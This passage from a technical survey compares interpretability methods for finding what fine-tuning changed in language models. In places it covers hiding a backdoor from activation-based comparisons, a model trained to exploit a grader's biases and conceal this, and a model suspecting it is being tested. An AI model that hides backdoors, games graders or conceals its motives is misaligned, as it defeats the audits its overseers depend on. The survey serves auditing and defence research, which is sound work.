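The researchers tested this on two pairs of base and reasoning models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The adapters for the smaller pair needed only 0.1 to 10 active features per layer on each token, compared with 20 to 200 for typical networks that imitate a whole MLP. A model that combined the reasoning model's attention and embeddings with the base model's MLPs disagreed with the reasoning model on the most likely next token in 28.5% of cases. Adding the adapters reduced this to between 9.2% and 13.6%.

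About 2.5% of the adapter features in the smaller pair accounted for the model's tendency to write "wait". Removing them cut the word's frequency from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and roughly halved the length of the answers. Accuracy fell on only one of four tests, from 26% to 20%. Only about 9% of all adapter features were directly related to distinctive reasoning behaviour. Most of the others resembled features for general language or technical subjects.

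The adapters cover every layer, so there is no gap at layer 20. But a difference present after layer 20 may have arisen at layer 12 and passed through unchanged, and it will then appear in the adapter for layer 12. The method has no features for changes in attention or for anything the two models' MLPs do in the same way. It also can't show whether a concept already existed in the base model.

### Attaching a model to a shared dictionary

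In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) propose a dictionary to which new models can be added later. They trained it on four base models with about 1 billion parameters each. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four use the same numbered features. For each piece of text, the models' feature strengths jointly determine which features are active. Half the time during training, only one randomly chosen model's strengths are used, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is available.

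To add another model, the researchers freeze everything already trained and fit only an encoder, a decoder and offsets for the new model, using the features active in the original models as a guide. They added Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model whose base version was already included, and the result explained slightly more variance than an SAE trained for that model alone (a ratio of 1.006). The existing feature descriptions then apply to the chat model, which saves much of the work of interpretation. The savings in training are smaller, since the new encoder and decoder are about as large as an ordinary SAE.

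Ognev and colleagues did not test whether the dictionary reveals differences between a base model and its chat version. The design may hide some of them, because it trains the added model to use features determined by the original models. A concept that exists only in the chat model would have no entry of its own, and overall reconstruction could still be good. A shared feature also may not do the same thing in each model. Scores for how features affect the output had a correlation of only about 0.5 between models.

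The main experiments used one depth, about 85% of the way through each model, and a middle layer gave different results. Someone working at another layer would first need a shared dictionary there.

### Methods without a dictionary

#### The Activation Difference Lens

The Activation Difference Lens averages the difference between two models' activations instead of dividing it into features. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, apply it as follows:

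1. Run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts.
2. At each of the five positions, average the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's.
3. Convert each average into a list of words that it promotes, and also add it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers unrelated questions.

Averaging the activation differences across texts removes the parts that vary with the text. If the difference is (1, 3) on one text and (1, −3) on another, the average is (1, 0), which keeps only the constant part. Training a model on a single topic often creates such a constant part, even on texts unrelated to that topic. For example, a model trained on cake recipes produced words such as "culinary".

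The researchers tested the lens on 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, such as believing a false fact or giving bad medical advice. They gave the results to an AI agent, which could also ask the models five questions. The agent identified the broad purpose of 91% of the models. An agent without the lens did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

These models are easier than most real cases. The researchers found little or no trace after ordinary chat training, and mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the signal. When half of the data was unrelated, no agent reliably identified the purpose of the fine-tuning. The lens is therefore poorly suited to finding out why a chat model refuses, but it is a good first test for a narrow change because it takes almost no compute and works at any layer. Delta-Crosscoder, which needs training, found about as much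 on similar models.

A developer can also hide a backdoor from this kind of comparison. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that methods comparing activations or outputs need some trace of the backdoor on ordinary text, and training can suppress that trace. Comparing the models' weights avoids this problem but is vulnerable to other tricks, such as reordering the units inside an MLP. No single method they tested resisted both kinds of evasion.

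#### Amplifying the difference in outputs

When the layer doesn't matter, a researcher can compare outputs directly. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic also used logit diff amplification, which changes the scores (logits) that the newer model gives to possible next tokens:

amplified score = new score + α (new score − old score)

If a token scores 2 in the new model and 1 in the old one, its amplified score with α = 1 is 3. Sampling from these scores exaggerates the differences between the two models. The amplified Sonnet 4.5 said more often, and earlier in its answers, that it suspected a test. This agrees with the SAE results but doesn't show which features or layers were responsible.

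#### Natural-language autoencoders

A natural-language autoencoder translates an activation into a written description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation and writes a few short passages about it. The second produces a reconstruction of the activation from those passages alone. Training rewards passages that make the reconstruction accurate.

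For model diffing, a researcher could apply the tool to the same token in both models and compare the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their autoencoders seem to transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, but they did not study this carefully.

They tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that another group had trained to exploit an automated grader's known biases and conceal that it was doing so. AI agents using the autoencoder could discover this hidden motive without seeing the model's training data, but agents using an SAE trained on the same generic text did not reliably do so. The choice of layer also mattered. An autoencoder just before the middle of the model produced descriptions that explicitly mentioned the grader's biases, while one two-thirds of the way through produced descriptions that mentioned only individual examples of them.

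The descriptions often contain false details. For example, an autoencoder may name a historical document that the text never mentions, although the text concerns the same period. Broad themes are more reliable than specific claims, especially when they recur over several neighbouring tokens. Two descriptions could also differ in wording by chance, so a comparison would need repeated samples from both models.

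An autoencoder that doesn't use a dictionary still has to be trained. For Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of training took 1.5 days on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours, after a preparatory stage. The researchers have released autoencoders for several open models, but using one trained at another layer presents the same problem as using a crosscoder from another layer.

### Choosing between the options

The table assumes the researcher can run both models. "Shared features" refers to whether the method can show what the two models have in common at the layer of interest.

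| Option | New training | Compares both models directly | Shared features | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder from a nearby layer | none | yes | only at its own layer | depends on the patching check |
| Base SAE on both models | none if the SAE exists | yes | yes, if the base SAE has them | useful for Claude Sonnet 4.5, unreadable results on Gemma 2 2B |
| Chat SAE with latent scaling | none if the SAE exists | yes | yes | one layer of one model pair |
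| Difference SAE | one SAE | yes | no | strong on one chat model, weaker on a backdoor |
| Stage-wise fine-tuning | four runs from an existing SAE | yes, over several stages | partly, as features that stay stable | finds known backdoors, with many false positives |
| Transcoder adapters | one adapter per layer | yes | no | good tests on two pairs of reasoning models |
| Shared dictionary | an encoder and decoder for each new model | no, each model joins separately | yes | good reconstruction, untested for finding differences |
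| Activation Difference Lens | none | yes | no | strong for narrow fine-tuning, poor for chat training |
| Natural-language autoencoder | hundreds of GPU-hours for a large model | no, it describes one activation at a time | only by comparing descriptions | useful in audits, but invents details |

For the refusals at layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, the released SAEs are the easiest place to start. If the researcher finds a likely feature in them, they can test it by steering and may not need a new dictionary. If they find nothing convincing, a difference SAE is a sensible next step.

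Training a new crosscoder is the better choice when the conclusion depends on what the two models share at that exact layer. For instance, to claim that fine-tuning gave an existing refusal feature a new direction, a researcher needs to see the same feature in both models. A crosscoder is also better for models with different architectures, where subtracting activations is meaningless and a researcher cannot simply reuse one model's dictionary on the other. The extra work can be small, because a difference SAE and a crosscoder train on the same pairs of activations. A researcher who has stored them for one can train the other without running either model again.
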